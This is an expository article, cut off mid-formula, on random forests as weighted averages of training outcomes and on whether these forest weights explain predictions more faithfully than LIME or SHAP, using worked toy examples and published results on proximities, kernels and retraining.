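# Do a random forest's own weights explain its predictions more faithfully than LIME or SHAP?

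## What is a random forest, and what would a faithful explanation of its prediction get right?

A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness. Leo Breiman gave the method its standard form in 2001. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, still count it among the most popular and successful methods in data science, particularly for data in tables. Each row of such a table is a training point, made up of input values, called features, and a known outcome. Predicting a numerical outcome, such as a rent, is called regression, and predicting a category is called classification. In classification, the trees usually vote instead of having their predictions averaged.

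### How a tree predicts and how a forest averages

A regression tree cuts the space of possible inputs into boxes. The algorithm starts with all the training points in one cell and tries every cut: each feature in turn, and each position between two neighbouring values of that feature. It scores a cut by how much it reduces the spread of the outcomes. In the notation of Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, slightly simplified, the gain from cutting a cell A into a left part L and a right part R is

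gain = [ S(A) − S(L) − S(R) ] / N

where N is the number of training points in A, and S is the sum of squared differences between the outcomes in a cell and their average. The algorithm takes the cut with the largest gain, places it halfway between the two data points on either side, and repeats the search inside each part until the cells are small. The final cells are the leaves. To predict for a new input, one follows the cuts down to a leaf and takes the average outcome of the training points there.

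Suppose the training data hold four flats, with floor areas of 40, 50, 90 and 100 square metres and monthly rents of 10, 12, 30 and 32 (in hundreds of euros). The rents average 21 and have a variance of 101. A cut between 50 and 90 leaves a variance of 1 on each side, so it lowers the variance by 100. Either of the other two cuts would lower it by only about 40. The tree therefore cuts at 70 square metres. If it stops there, it predicts a rent of 11 for every flat below 70 square metres, such as one of 60, and 31 for every flat above.

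A forest adds randomness in two places. Before growing each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the training set but drawn at random with replacement, so some points appear several times and about a third never appear. Then, at every cut, it searches only a small random subset of the features. The trees grow deep, without pruning, and the forest averages their predictions. Biau and Scornet list the defaults of randomForest, a common R package: 500 trees, a third of the features at each cut, and no further cutting once a cell holds fewer than five points.

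The randomness looks wasteful, since each tree sees less than it could. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, explained why it pays. For trees whose predictions are right on average, he proved that

error of the forest ≤ ρ × average error of a tree

where error means expected squared error and ρ is a weighted correlation between the mistakes of two independently grown trees. Averaging trees that all make the same mistakes gains nothing, while weakly related mistakes largely cancel. The effect can be big. On a classification task with sonar signals and 60 features, Breiman's forest got 15.9% of the test cases wrong, while he estimated the error of its individual trees at 31.7%.

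### Why a forest counts as a black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a "black box" if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. A large random forest is a black box in the second sense because of its size, even though anyone who has the file can print every split and leaf.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a test called simulatability, which a model passes if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The rent tree passes easily. But if a forest has 500 trees, each trained on 1,000 points with at most five points per leaf, then each tree has at least 200 leaves and the forest has at least 100,000. A single prediction uses only one path through each tree, but at roughly eight comparisons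 per path, a person would still have to make about 4,000 comparisons and then average 500 numbers. Lipton doubts that trees are interpretable by nature, and suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Breiman had already called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

When a model isn't built to be interpretable, people use post-hoc explanations, which they compute after training. Many of these rely on a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the complicated one, either everywhere or near one input. LIME, for instance, fits a weighted linear surrogate to a model's outputs around one input. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features.

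Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Rudin goes further, arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model, so any explanation that is really simpler must be wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the errors affect what the user wanted to know, which varies from user to user.

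### Three things an explanation can be faithful to

Researchers have no single test of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score features, lists several tests that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Another removes the top-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. A method whose scores add up by construction passes the first test automatically, regardless of how it does on the second. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also covers methods that score training points. Researchers check these methods by removing points from the training data and comparing the scores with the actual effect.

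An explanation can therefore be faithful to three things. It is faithful to the predicted number if one can recover the prediction from it. It is faithful to the response to inputs if it gives the model's new prediction when the input changes and the model stays the same. It is faithful to the response to training data if it gives the new prediction after the model is retrained on changed data.

The 60-square-metre flat is enough to pull these apart:

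- "The prediction is 11, whatever the floor area" recovers the number. It fails on inputs, because at 80 square metres the tree predicts 31.
- "Crossing 70 square metres adds 20" is exactly right about inputs, and one cannot get the number 11 out of it.
- "11 below 70 square metres, 31 above" is right about both, and no help in working out that the prediction would have been 13 if the 50-square-metre flat had rented for 16.
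- "Adding 2 to the rent of either small flat adds 1 to the prediction" is right about retraining, at least for modest changes, and leaves open what the tree predicts at 80 square metres.
- "The prediction is the average rent of the two small flats" recovers the number. It also suggests that a rent of 28 for the 50-square-metre flat would have given 19. Retraining gives 30, because the best cut moves to 45 square metres and the 60-square-metre flat lands in a leaf with the three dearer ones.

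The last case occurs only in models that use the outcomes twice, once to choose the cuts and once to fill the leaves. Curth and colleagues note that this is why the textbook formulas for the influence of a single training point don't apply directly to trees.

These gaps also matter in real applications. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the scores but still wrongly predict how a person's score would change if only their race were different.

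The response to training data is harder to check, because nobody can observe a training point's contribution directly. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) avoids this problem for a class of models pre-trained on synthetic tables. A controllable generator produces the tables, so each training task carries a record of its origin and the experimenters can change the training corpus at will. The experiments show a clear gap between attributions that agree with the record of origin and attributions that hold up when the corpus changes. The experiment takes much less computation for a forest, since one can usually grow it again.

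### Measuring fidelity near one input

For the response to inputs there is a standard measure. Ribeiro and colleagues asked that an explanation be "locally faithful", meaning that it matches how the model behaves in the vicinity of the input in question. They add that this does not make it faithful globally, since a feature can matter a great deal overall and hardly at all near one input. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, turned the requirement into a number. Write f for the model and gₓ for the explanation made at the input x, itself a simple function that one can evaluate at other inputs. Local fidelity is then

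E[ loss( gₓ(x′), f(x′) ) ]

where x′ is a nearby input drawn from a distribution pₓ centred on x, and the expectation runs over both x and x′. Lower is better. In their experiments they rescaled every feature to variance one, took x from the test data, drew five nearby points for each from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.1, and used squared error as the loss.

The detail that matters is the prime on the x. Plumb and colleagues observe that most evaluations had compared the explanation with the model at x alone, and they show how badly this can go with a flat explanation:

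gₓ(x′) = 0 · x′ + f(x)

A linear explanation can set every slope to zero and use the prediction itself as the constant. It then has no error at x, for any model. Its error away from x can be arbitrarily large, because the constant absorbs the effect of every feature, and a reader learns nothing about why the model made this prediction. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) raise the general worry that an explanation can be correct, and in that sense faithful, while stating only trivialities.

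Plumb, Perer and colleagues later named the two versions neighbourhood fidelity and point fidelity in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019). They reported both because earlier work had used the point version.

The neighbourhood version also has a weakness when the model is a forest, because a tree's prediction changes only in steps. Around the 60-square-metre flat, if x′ ranges evenly from 55 to 65 square metres, the constant explanation correctly has no error, because the prediction doesn't change in that range. If x′ ranges evenly from 40 to 80, a quarter of the points land beyond the cut, the explanation is off by 20 at each of them, and the expected squared error is 100. A forest has many more steps, most of them much smaller, but at almost any input a small enough neighbourhood will still contain none. So a fidelity score for a forest means little unless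 we know how wide pₓ was, and the right width depends on which changes to the input we care about.

### The model and the world

All of these tests concern the model, not the world that produced its data. Plumb and colleagues call their measure "causal" in the sense that it concerns how the model's output responds to changes in the input, which anyone can study by changing the input and reading the output. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A faithful explanation of the model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Anyone who concluded that asthma itself protects patients, and treated them less urgently, would put them in danger.

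People often make this mistake. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers, largely from business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data and not just about the model; in leading journals the share was 16.1%. They then simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the true relationship between features and outcome. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were far off even where the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause. Part of the problem arises before any explanation method is applied, because models with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different features. A perfectly faithful explanation of one model may therefore not hold for another model or for the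 world.

An explanation of a forest therefore has to be faithful only to the forest, and the forest's own weights are an unusual candidate. Its prediction is exactly a weighted average of the training outcomes, and the weights come from the trees themselves, so nobody needs to fit a surrogate to find them. Do these weights explain a prediction more faithfully than LIME or SHAP? If so, are they more faithful to the predicted value, to how the prediction changes with the inputs, or to how it changes with the training data?

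## How can a forest's prediction be written as a weighted average of training outcomes?

The rent tree predicted 11 for a flat of 60 square metres because the two small flats rented for 10 and 12. One can write that prediction as a sum over all four flats in the training data:

1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 12 + 0 × 30 + 0 × 32 = 11

Any regression tree allows this. A training point in the same leaf as the new input gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of training points in that leaf, and every other training point gets 0. A forest averages the predictions of its trees, so a training point's weight in the forest is the average of its weights in the trees. For a forest of T trees,

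wᵢ(x) = (1/T) × Σₜ 1[ point i is in x's leaf in tree t ] / nₜ(x)

prediction at x = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × yᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome of training point i, nₜ(x) is the number of training points in the leaf that x reaches in tree t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The derivation, which Curth and colleagues set out in this form, only changes the order of two sums. The forest adds up outcomes within each leaf and then across trees, while the formula adds up each point's shares across trees and then across points. The result is therefore exactly the forest's prediction.

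These numbers are the forest weights. They are never negative, and they sum to one because each tree's weights sum to one. So a forest can never predict a value above the highest training outcome or below the lowest.

Statisticians call a method a smoother if its prediction is a weighted sum of training outcomes. Nearest-neighbour averaging and linear regression are both smoothers, though the weights in linear regression can be negative. Both are linear smoothers, meaning their weights depend only on the inputs. A forest is an adaptive smoother because its cuts, and therefore its weights, also depend on the outcomes. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) treats the weighted-average form of a forest's prediction as long established.

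### A forest small enough to work by hand

Take six training points with two features, x1 and x2.

| Point | x1 | x2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 30 |

The forest has three trees, each with three leaves of two points. There is no bootstrap sampling, so every tree uses all six points.

- Tree 1 cuts x1 at 3 and at 7. Its leaves are A and B (average 11), C and D (21), and E and F (35).
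- Tree 2 cuts x1 at 7, then cuts the lower part at x2 = 5. Its leaves are A and C (15), B and D (17), and E and F (35).
- Tree 3 cuts x1 at 3, then cuts the upper part at x2 = 5. Its leaves are A and B (11), C and E (30), and D and F (26).

The usual algorithm grows Tree 1 on these data if every leaf must hold at least two points. It grows Tree 2 if it may use only x2 for its second cut. Tree 3 cuts x1 at 3, although cutting it at 7 would reduce the spread of the outcomes more. A tree like this comes from a random forest variant that also picks the position of some cuts at random.

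The query x1 = 5, x2 = 4 shares a leaf with C and D in tree 1, with A and C in tree 2, and with C and E in tree 3.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Tree 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Tree 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 30 |
| Forest | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 22 |

The forest predicts (21 + 15 + 30) / 3 = 22. The weighted average of the training outcomes is also 22, since 20/2 + (10 + 22 + 40)/6 = 10 + 12.

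The three trees split only at x1 = 3, x1 = 7 and x2 = 5, so they divide the plane into six cells. The weights and the prediction are constant within each cell, so one table, with the weights in brackets, can describe the whole forest.

| | x1 up to 3 | x1 from 3 to 7 | x1 above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 at most 5 | 12.33 (A 1/2, B 1/3, C 1/6) | 22 (C 1/2; A, D, E 1/6 each) | 33.33 (E 1/2, F 1/3, C 1/6) |
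| x2 above 5 | 13 (B 1/2, A 1/3, D 1/6) | 21.33 (D 1/2; B, C, F 1/6 each) | 32 (F 1/2, E 1/3, D 1/6) |

Raising x2 past 5 adds 0.67 to the prediction when x1 is low, subtracts 0.67 when x1 is in the middle and subtracts 1.33 when x1 is high. In the middle column, the prediction changes only slightly even though the weights change a lot. A and E lose all their weight, B and F gain weight, and C and D swap weights.

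### Bootstrap samples and out-of-bag predictions

In an ordinary forest, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, so a training point's weight also depends on how many times the sample includes it. If the sample for tree 1 had included C twice and D once, the average in their leaf would be (20 + 20 + 22)/3 = 20.67, and the weights would be 2/3 for C and 1/3 for D. A training point left out of the sample gets no weight from that tree, even if it would fall into the same leaf as the point being predicted.

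The missed points also make it possible to test a forest without separate test data. A training point is out of bag in every tree whose sample missed it, and predicting the point using only those trees gives its out-of-bag prediction.

Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, defined weights for this case, which they call RF-GAP. With the repeat counts written out, the weight of training point j in the out-of-bag prediction for point i is

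wᵢⱼ = (1/|Sᵢ|) × Σ cⱼ(t) × 1[ j is in i's leaf in tree t ] / Mᵢ(t)

where the sum runs over Sᵢ, the set of trees for which i is out of bag. The count cⱼ(t) is the number of times j appears in the sample for tree t, and Mᵢ(t) is the number of sampled points in i's leaf, repeats included. They prove that these weights sum to one and reproduce the out-of-bag regression prediction exactly, by the same change in the order of summation as before. A new input is out of bag in every tree, so Sᵢ is then the whole forest and the formula yields the weights of the ordinary prediction. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, use it in both ways.

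The 2022 definition omits the repeat count cⱼ(t), while *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) includes it. In the example with C drawn twice, omitting the count would give C and D weights of 1/3 each, and the tree would appear to predict 14 instead of 20.67. This looks like only a notation error, since the 2022 proof sums over the leaf with repeats.

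A training point's weights depend on whether the prediction comes from the full forest or is out-of-bag. When the full forest in the running example predicts point C, C's own outcome gets half the weight. An out-of-bag prediction uses only trees that were not trained on the point, so the point's own weight is always zero.

### Why older proximity measures miss the prediction

Breiman had already proposed measuring the similarity of two points by the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. *RFX* (2025), which describes a software package for forests, still defines proximity this way and lists its uses in finding outliers, forming clusters and drawing maps of the data. Rescaling proximities to sum to one does not always give the forest's weights, but it does in the running example. At the query, C has a proximity of 1 and A, D and E have 1/3 each, which rescale to 1/2 for C and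 1/6 for each of the others.

It works only because every leaf has the same size. Suppose tree 2 had stopped after its first cut, leaving A, B, C and D together in a leaf with an average of 16. The forest would then predict (21 + 16 + 30)/3 = 22.33. The query now shares a leaf with C three times, with D twice, and with A, B and E once each, so the rescaled proximities give

(3 × 20 + 2 × 22 + 10 + 12 + 40) / 8 = 20.75

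The big leaf contributes four of the eight shared leaves, which is too much because the forest gives each tree a weight of one third. The forest weights avoid this by dividing by leaf size within each tree.

Bootstrap sampling causes a second error. Breiman's proximity ignores whether a tree trained on a point. Classification trees usually grow until each leaf contains sampled points of only one class, so two sampled points of different classes can't share a leaf. Rhodes and colleagues argue that this exaggerates how well the forest separates the classes. The R package randomForest uses a variant that counts only the trees for which both points are out of bag. This avoids the exaggeration, but neither point's outcome entered any leaf average in those trees, so the variant doesn't measure how much one point contributed to the other's prediction.

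Rhodes and colleagues used each kind of proximity as weights on 19 public datasets and compared the resulting error rates with the forest's own. On a heart disease dataset, the forest had an out-of-bag error of 41.7%. The error rate from Breiman's proximities differed from that by 30.2 percentage points, and from the forest's error on held-out test data by 11.5 points. RF-GAP matched both. It matched the test error on every dataset but one, where it was off by 2.3 points, which they attributed to random tie-breaking in the forest. Matching error rates are weak evidence on their own, since two methods can make equally many mistakes on different cases, but a proof also supports RF-GAP's match with the forest.

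### Class probabilities and votes

The same weights work for classification if we code the outcome as 1 for the class of interest and 0 for the rest. A leaf's average is then the share of its training points in that class, and the forest averages those shares to estimate the probability of the class. Rosaler and colleagues stress that the weighted sum equals this estimated probability, not the predicted class. The forest then predicts the class with the highest probability.

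In Breiman's original method, the trees vote instead of averaging their shares. Each tree rounds its share to 0 or 1 before the forest counts the votes, which can change the prediction. Suppose three trees have shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 for a class. Two of the three trees vote for the class, so the forest predicts it. The weighted sum equals the average, 0.4, so a forest that used it would reject the class.

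If every leaf is pure, the shares are already 0 or 1 and rounding changes nothing. The proof that RF-GAP reproduces a majority vote relies on this. A voting forest whose trees stop earlier has no such guarantee, and Curth and colleagues restrict their account to trees that average. In practice, whether a forest votes or averages depends on the software. Forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, average the trees' probabilities instead of taking a vote as Breiman's did, according to the *Ensemble methods* page of its user guide.

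Olson and Wyner (2018) explain in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* that the share of votes is also a poor estimate of a class's probability. If every tree correctly put that probability at about 0.7, every tree would vote for the class and the share of votes would be 1.

### Reading the weights from a fitted forest

Nobody has to retrain or modify a forest to get its weights. The procedure is:

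1. Send the training points and the query down every tree and note which leaf each one reaches. In scikit-learn a method called apply returns these leaf numbers, as one can see in the source code that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, distributes.
2. In each tree, find the training points in the query's leaf and count how often each appears in that tree's bootstrap sample. This requires the software to have stored the samples, or the random seeds that produced them.
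3. Divide each count by the total for the leaf, then average over the trees.
4. Multiply the weights by the training outcomes, add up, and compare the result with the forest's prediction. Any difference beyond rounding points to a mistake, most likely in the bootstrap counts or because the forest votes.

With 500 trees and at most five distinct training points per leaf, computing the weights for one query means adding up at most 2,500 entries, however large the training set. Computation time becomes a problem when someone wants the weights between all pairs of N training points. The obvious program compares every pair in each of the T trees, which takes about N² × T steps. *RFX* attributes the absence of proximity matrices from most modern Python libraries to such computational demands.

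Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, show that most of this work is unnecessary, because two points that never share a leaf have a weight of zero. Their method describes each point by a long list with one entry for every leaf in the forest. At most T of the entries differ from zero, one for each tree. Multiplying these lists with software that skips zeros gives exactly the same weights in about

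N × T × (h + λ)

steps, where h is the average depth of a tree and λ is the average number of training points in a point's leaf. For a million points, 100 trees, a depth of 20 and five points to a leaf, that is 2.5 billion steps instead of 100 trillion. On a million points from a particle physics dataset, the computation took Aumon and colleagues less than a minute and less than 16 gigabytes of memory, not counting the time to train the forest. The advantage shrinks if the trees are shallow, because large leaves mean that many more pairs meet.

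### Which training points can get any weight at all?

Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, found a limit on the weights that holds however the trees split the data. The limit is based on k-potential nearest neighbours. A training point is a k-potential nearest neighbour of the query if the box with these two points at opposite corners, and sides parallel to the axes, contains at most k training points, including the point itself.

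Suppose a forest uses no bootstrap sampling and has at most k training points in each leaf. Each leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so a leaf containing both the query and a training point contains the whole box between them. That smaller box therefore holds at most k training points, so only k-potential nearest neighbours of the query can receive weight.

In the running example, k is 2. The box between the query (5, 4) and A contains A and C, and the box between the query and F contains F and D. Each of the other four boxes contains only its own point. All six points therefore qualify as potential neighbours, but the trees gave B and F no weight. Lin and Jeon show that when a forest uses the outcomes to choose cuts, it distributes weight among the potential neighbours according to how much each feature matters near the query.

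Biau and Devroye (2010), in *On the layered nearest neighbour estimate, the bagged nearest neighbour estimate*, study the strictest case, k = 1, where the box must contain no other training point. They call a training point that meets this condition a layered nearest neighbour. The query's layered nearest neighbours are B, C, D and E. A isn't one, and could get its weight of 1/6 only because the leaves hold two points. Whether a box is empty depends only on the order of the values along each feature, so replacing a feature by its logarithm doesn't change the set of layered nearest neighbours. Ordinary nearest neighbours can change, because they depend on the features' units.

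For n points spread over d features with a reasonably smooth density, Biau and Devroye prove that the expected number of layered neighbours grows like

2ᵈ × (log n)ᵈ⁻¹ / (d − 1)!

With two features, this number is about 28 for 1,000 points and about 55 for a million. A forest with one-point leaves and no bootstrap sampling can't average over more points than that. If it also chooses its cuts without using the outcomes, its expected squared error is at least the variance of the noise divided by this number, so a thousand times more data only halves the lower bound. Larger leaves allow the forest to average over more points.

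The limit quickly becomes less useful as features are added. At 1,000 points, the formula gives about 190 neighbours for three features and about 880 for four, and for five it exceeds the number of points. On a typical table with dozens of features, considering only potential neighbours therefore rules out very few points, unless the features are strongly related. For example, if the data lie along a diagonal line, a query on that line has at most two layered neighbours.

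Bootstrap sampling loosens the rule, because a point that was blocked becomes eligible whenever the sample happens to miss all the points in its way. Fernández-González, Bielza and Larrañaga (2019), in *Random Forests for Regression as a Weighted Sum of k-Potential Nearest Neighbors*, turn this into an upper bound for trees that grow until each leaf contains one point. If the box between the query and a training point contains r points, then that training point can receive weight from a tree only if the sample includes it and misses the other r − 1. Averaged over all possible samples, its weight is therefore at most

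(1 − (r − 1)/n)ⁿ − (1 − r/n)ⁿ

For large n, the bound comes to 63% when the box contains only the point itself, 23% when it contains one other point and 9% when it contains two others. The bound holds for every way of choosing the cuts.

### The forest as a kernel

Kernel smoothing is an older way to build a weighted average. One picks a function K, the kernel, that is large for similar inputs and small for different ones, and predicts

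Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) × yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

A common kernel is a bell curve whose width the analyst sets. Scornet (2015), in *Random forests and kernel methods*, used Breiman's proximity as the kernel instead and named the result KeRF. In effect, KeRF pools the training points from all of the query's leaves and takes one average, while the forest averages within each leaf and then across trees. Both give 22 in the running example, but with the uncut second tree, KeRF gives 20.75 and the forest gives 22.33.

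If no outcome is negative and every leaf contains between a and b points, Scornet proves that

| forest / KeRF − 1 | ≤ (b − a) / a

so the two agree exactly when all leaves are the same size. Otherwise the guarantee is loose. In the altered example it allows a gap of 100% and the true gap is 7.6%. For leaves of one to five points it allows the forest's prediction to be five times KeRF's. Aumon and colleagues also use the name KeRF, but for a kernel that divides each shared leaf by its size. Without bootstrap sampling that kernel is identical to the forest weights, so a forest is exactly a kernel smoother if one chooses the kernel this way.

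The practical gain is that one can ask what shape the kernel has. For real forests nobody has a formula, so Olson and Wyner analysed a simplified one. Its features run from 0 to 1. Some are strong, meaning that they are related to the outcome, and the others are weak. At each cut the algorithm draws a few features at random, ignores the weak ones if it has drawn any strong one, and cuts at a random position. For trees with M leaves, the proximity between the origin and a point x is then roughly

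exp( −log M × ( p × sum of x's strong features + q × sum of x's weak features ) )

where p and q are the probabilities that a cut uses a particular strong or a particular weak feature. Take one feature of each kind and 100 leaves. If the algorithm draws a single feature per cut, p and q are both 1/2, and moving 0.5 away along either feature lowers the proximity to 0.32. If it draws both features each time, it always cuts the strong one. Moving 0.5 along the strong feature then lowers the proximity to 0.10, while moving along the weak feature has no effect.

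Olson and Wyner also simulated ordinary forests on 1,000 points with 50 features, of which only the first affected the class. The true probability of class 1 was 0.3 when that feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise. A forest that considered one random feature per cut gave weight to points on both sides of zero, and its estimated probabilities shifted towards 0.5. With 30 features per cut, only points on the positive side carried weight for a query on that side, and the estimates centred on 0.3 and 0.7. Both forests misclassified 30% of cases, the lowest error rate possible on these data.

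## Do the weights predict what happens when the training data change?

Suppose a tree makes one cut and is trained on four points at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 with outcomes 0, 0, 10 and 10. The best cut is at 2.5, so a query at 2.2 shares a leaf with the first two points. Each has a weight of 1/2, and the tree predicts 0. If the second outcome changes to 10, the old weights give 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10 = 5. But a tree regrown on the new data cuts at 1.5, so the query shares a leaf with the three points whose outcomes are now 10, and the tree predicts 10.

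So a tree has the form of a linear smoother but is not one. Knaus (2024) makes the same distinction in *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes*. His method for rewriting estimates as weighted sums requires only that the weights exist, and he explicitly allows them to depend on the outcomes and on chance.

### How far the fixed weights can be trusted

The weights give the correct prediction as the second outcome, v, rises to about 5.36. Below that value, the regrown tree cuts at 2.5, because that cut leaves a smaller sum of squared differences within the leaves (v²/2) than a cut at 1.5 does (2(10 − v)²/3). The tree therefore predicts v/2, exactly as the weights imply. When v passes 5.36, the cut moves to 1.5 and the prediction jumps from 2.68 to 8.45.

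The same reasoning applies to any tree. If there are no ties, each cut scored better than every alternative by some margin, so a small enough change in the training outcomes leaves all the cuts in place. If the algorithm also repeats its random choices, the forest weights are the exact slope of the retrained prediction with respect to those outcomes. But the change may have to be extremely small. A deep forest makes tens of thousands of cuts, many of them among a handful of points, so even a tiny change will move at least one. Moving one cut in one of 500 trees usually has little effect on the prediction, but many trees can change together.

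In the running example, the weights correctly predict the effect of a small increase in one point's outcome, but not of a larger one. At the query (5, 4) the forest predicts 22, and point C has an outcome of 20 and a weight of 1/2. Suppose we raise C's outcome and regrow the trees with the same random choices, so tree 3 again starts by cutting x1 at 3, and trees 2 and 3 may use only x2 for their second cut. Until C's outcome reaches 24, the prediction rises by half the increase, as the weights imply. At 32 the weights imply a prediction of 28, but in the regrown forest the query shares a leaf with C and E in all three trees, and the prediction is 36. The prediction has risen by 14 and C's outcome by only 12, which can't happen in a smoother with fixed, non-negative weights that sum to one.

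### Textbook formulas that fail

Statisticians have convenient formulas for linear smoothers. If every outcome carries independent noise of variance σ², then

variance of the prediction = σ² × Σ wᵢ²

At the query in the running example the squared weights sum to 1/3, so the formula gives σ²/3. Another formula gives the error a model would make on training point i if it had been trained without that point. For linear regression and many other linear smoothers, it is

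(yᵢ − prediction at i) / (1 − wᵢᵢ)

where wᵢᵢ is the point's weight in its own prediction. Nobody has to retrain anything to use it. Both formulas assume that the weights don't respond to the outcomes, so neither carries over to an ordinary forest.

Curth and colleagues tested the variance formula by simulating 500 training points with five features, drawing new outcomes for the same inputs 20 times, and refitting the forest each time. The predictions varied substantially more than the formula implies, except when fully grown trees predicted their own training points, because such trees return each point's own outcome. Next, they grew trees on shuffled outcomes and filled the leaves with the real ones, so that the cuts had nothing to do with the outcomes being averaged. The formula then underestimated the variance by even more. It predicted the variance well only when they also kept the same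 trees for all 20 draws.

The missing variance therefore comes from the trees changing between refits. Learning the cuts from the outcomes reduces this variance, because it makes some trees more likely than others. The formula still ranked the variances correctly among forests with trees of the same depth, so it is useful for comparing them.

### Totally randomised and honest trees

The cuts in totally randomised trees don't depend on the outcomes, so the trees are linear smoothers. If the random draws stay the same, the trees' weights predict the effect of any change in the outcomes, however large. However, these trees are as likely to cut on an irrelevant feature as on a relevant one.

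Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, call a tree honest if it uses each training point's outcome to place cuts or to fill leaves, but not both. In *Narrowing the Gap* (2013), each tree randomly assigns every point to one of these two jobs with equal probability. *Asymptotic Normality for Multivariate Random Forest Estimators* (2020) explains that the algorithm may still use the inputs of the leaf-filling points to place cuts, but not their outcomes. *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* (2023) proves that, given the inputs, a point's weight in an honest tree is independent of its own outcome.

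Suppose we use one copy of the four-point data to place the cut and another to fill the leaves. If we raise the leaf-filling outcome at x = 2 to 10, the regrown tree predicts 5 at the query, which matches the prediction we calculate from the weights. If we instead raise the cut-placing outcome at x = 2 to 10, the cut moves to 1.5, and the query's leaf now holds leaf-filling outcomes of 0, 10 and 10. The prediction goes from 0 to 6.67, even though the point we changed has a weight of zero both before and after the change.

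Honesty also holds only within each tree, not across the forest. Wager and Athey divide the data afresh for each tree, so each point is used to place cuts in some trees and to fill leaves in others. Changing its outcome can still move cuts, so the forest is not a linear smoother. Using the same division for every tree would avoid this, but half of the outcomes would never enter the average, and the weights could not predict the effect of changing them. Wager and Athey wanted honesty for another reason, to get valid confidence intervals, and they found that it can also lower the forest's error.

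*A Comparison of Resampling and Recursive Partitioning Methods in Random Forest* (2017) uses "honest" more broadly, to include conditional inference trees, because they choose cuts by a statistical test instead of by the reduction in spread. But the test measures association with the outcome, so the outcomes still influence the cuts, and these trees don't meet Wager and Athey's definition.

### Deleting a point is a different change

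The weights describe what happens when an outcome changes. People often want to know what would happen if a training point were absent, and the answer can differ even if the trees stay as they are. Without the point, each leaf that held it averages the remaining outcomes. In the running example, where the forest predicts 22:

| Deleted point | Outcome | Weight | New prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
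| A | 10 | 1/6 | 23.67 | +1.67 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 1/2 | 24 | +2 |
| D | 22 | 1/6 | 21.67 | −0.33 |
| E | 40 | 1/6 | 18.67 | −3.33 |
| F | 30 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

C has three times E's weight, but deleting E changes the prediction more. A, D and E have equal weights, but deleting each has a quite different effect. Deleting one point from a leaf of n points changes the leaf's average by (average − outcome)/(n − 1), so the effect depends on how far the point's outcome is from the average as well as on how many points share the leaf.

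### The same weights for boosted trees

Much of the evidence about retraining comes from gradient boosting, the other popular way to combine trees. A boosted model starts from the average outcome. Each new tree then predicts the residuals, meaning the errors that remain, and the model adds a fraction λ of that tree's prediction. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, derived training-point weights for boosted models that minimise squared error. In the 2026 version of the paper, the derivation is a short recursion. Let K be a table whose row i holds the weights for the prediction at training point i. At the start every entry is 1/N, and after tree t

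Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + λ Wₜ (I − Kₜ₋₁)

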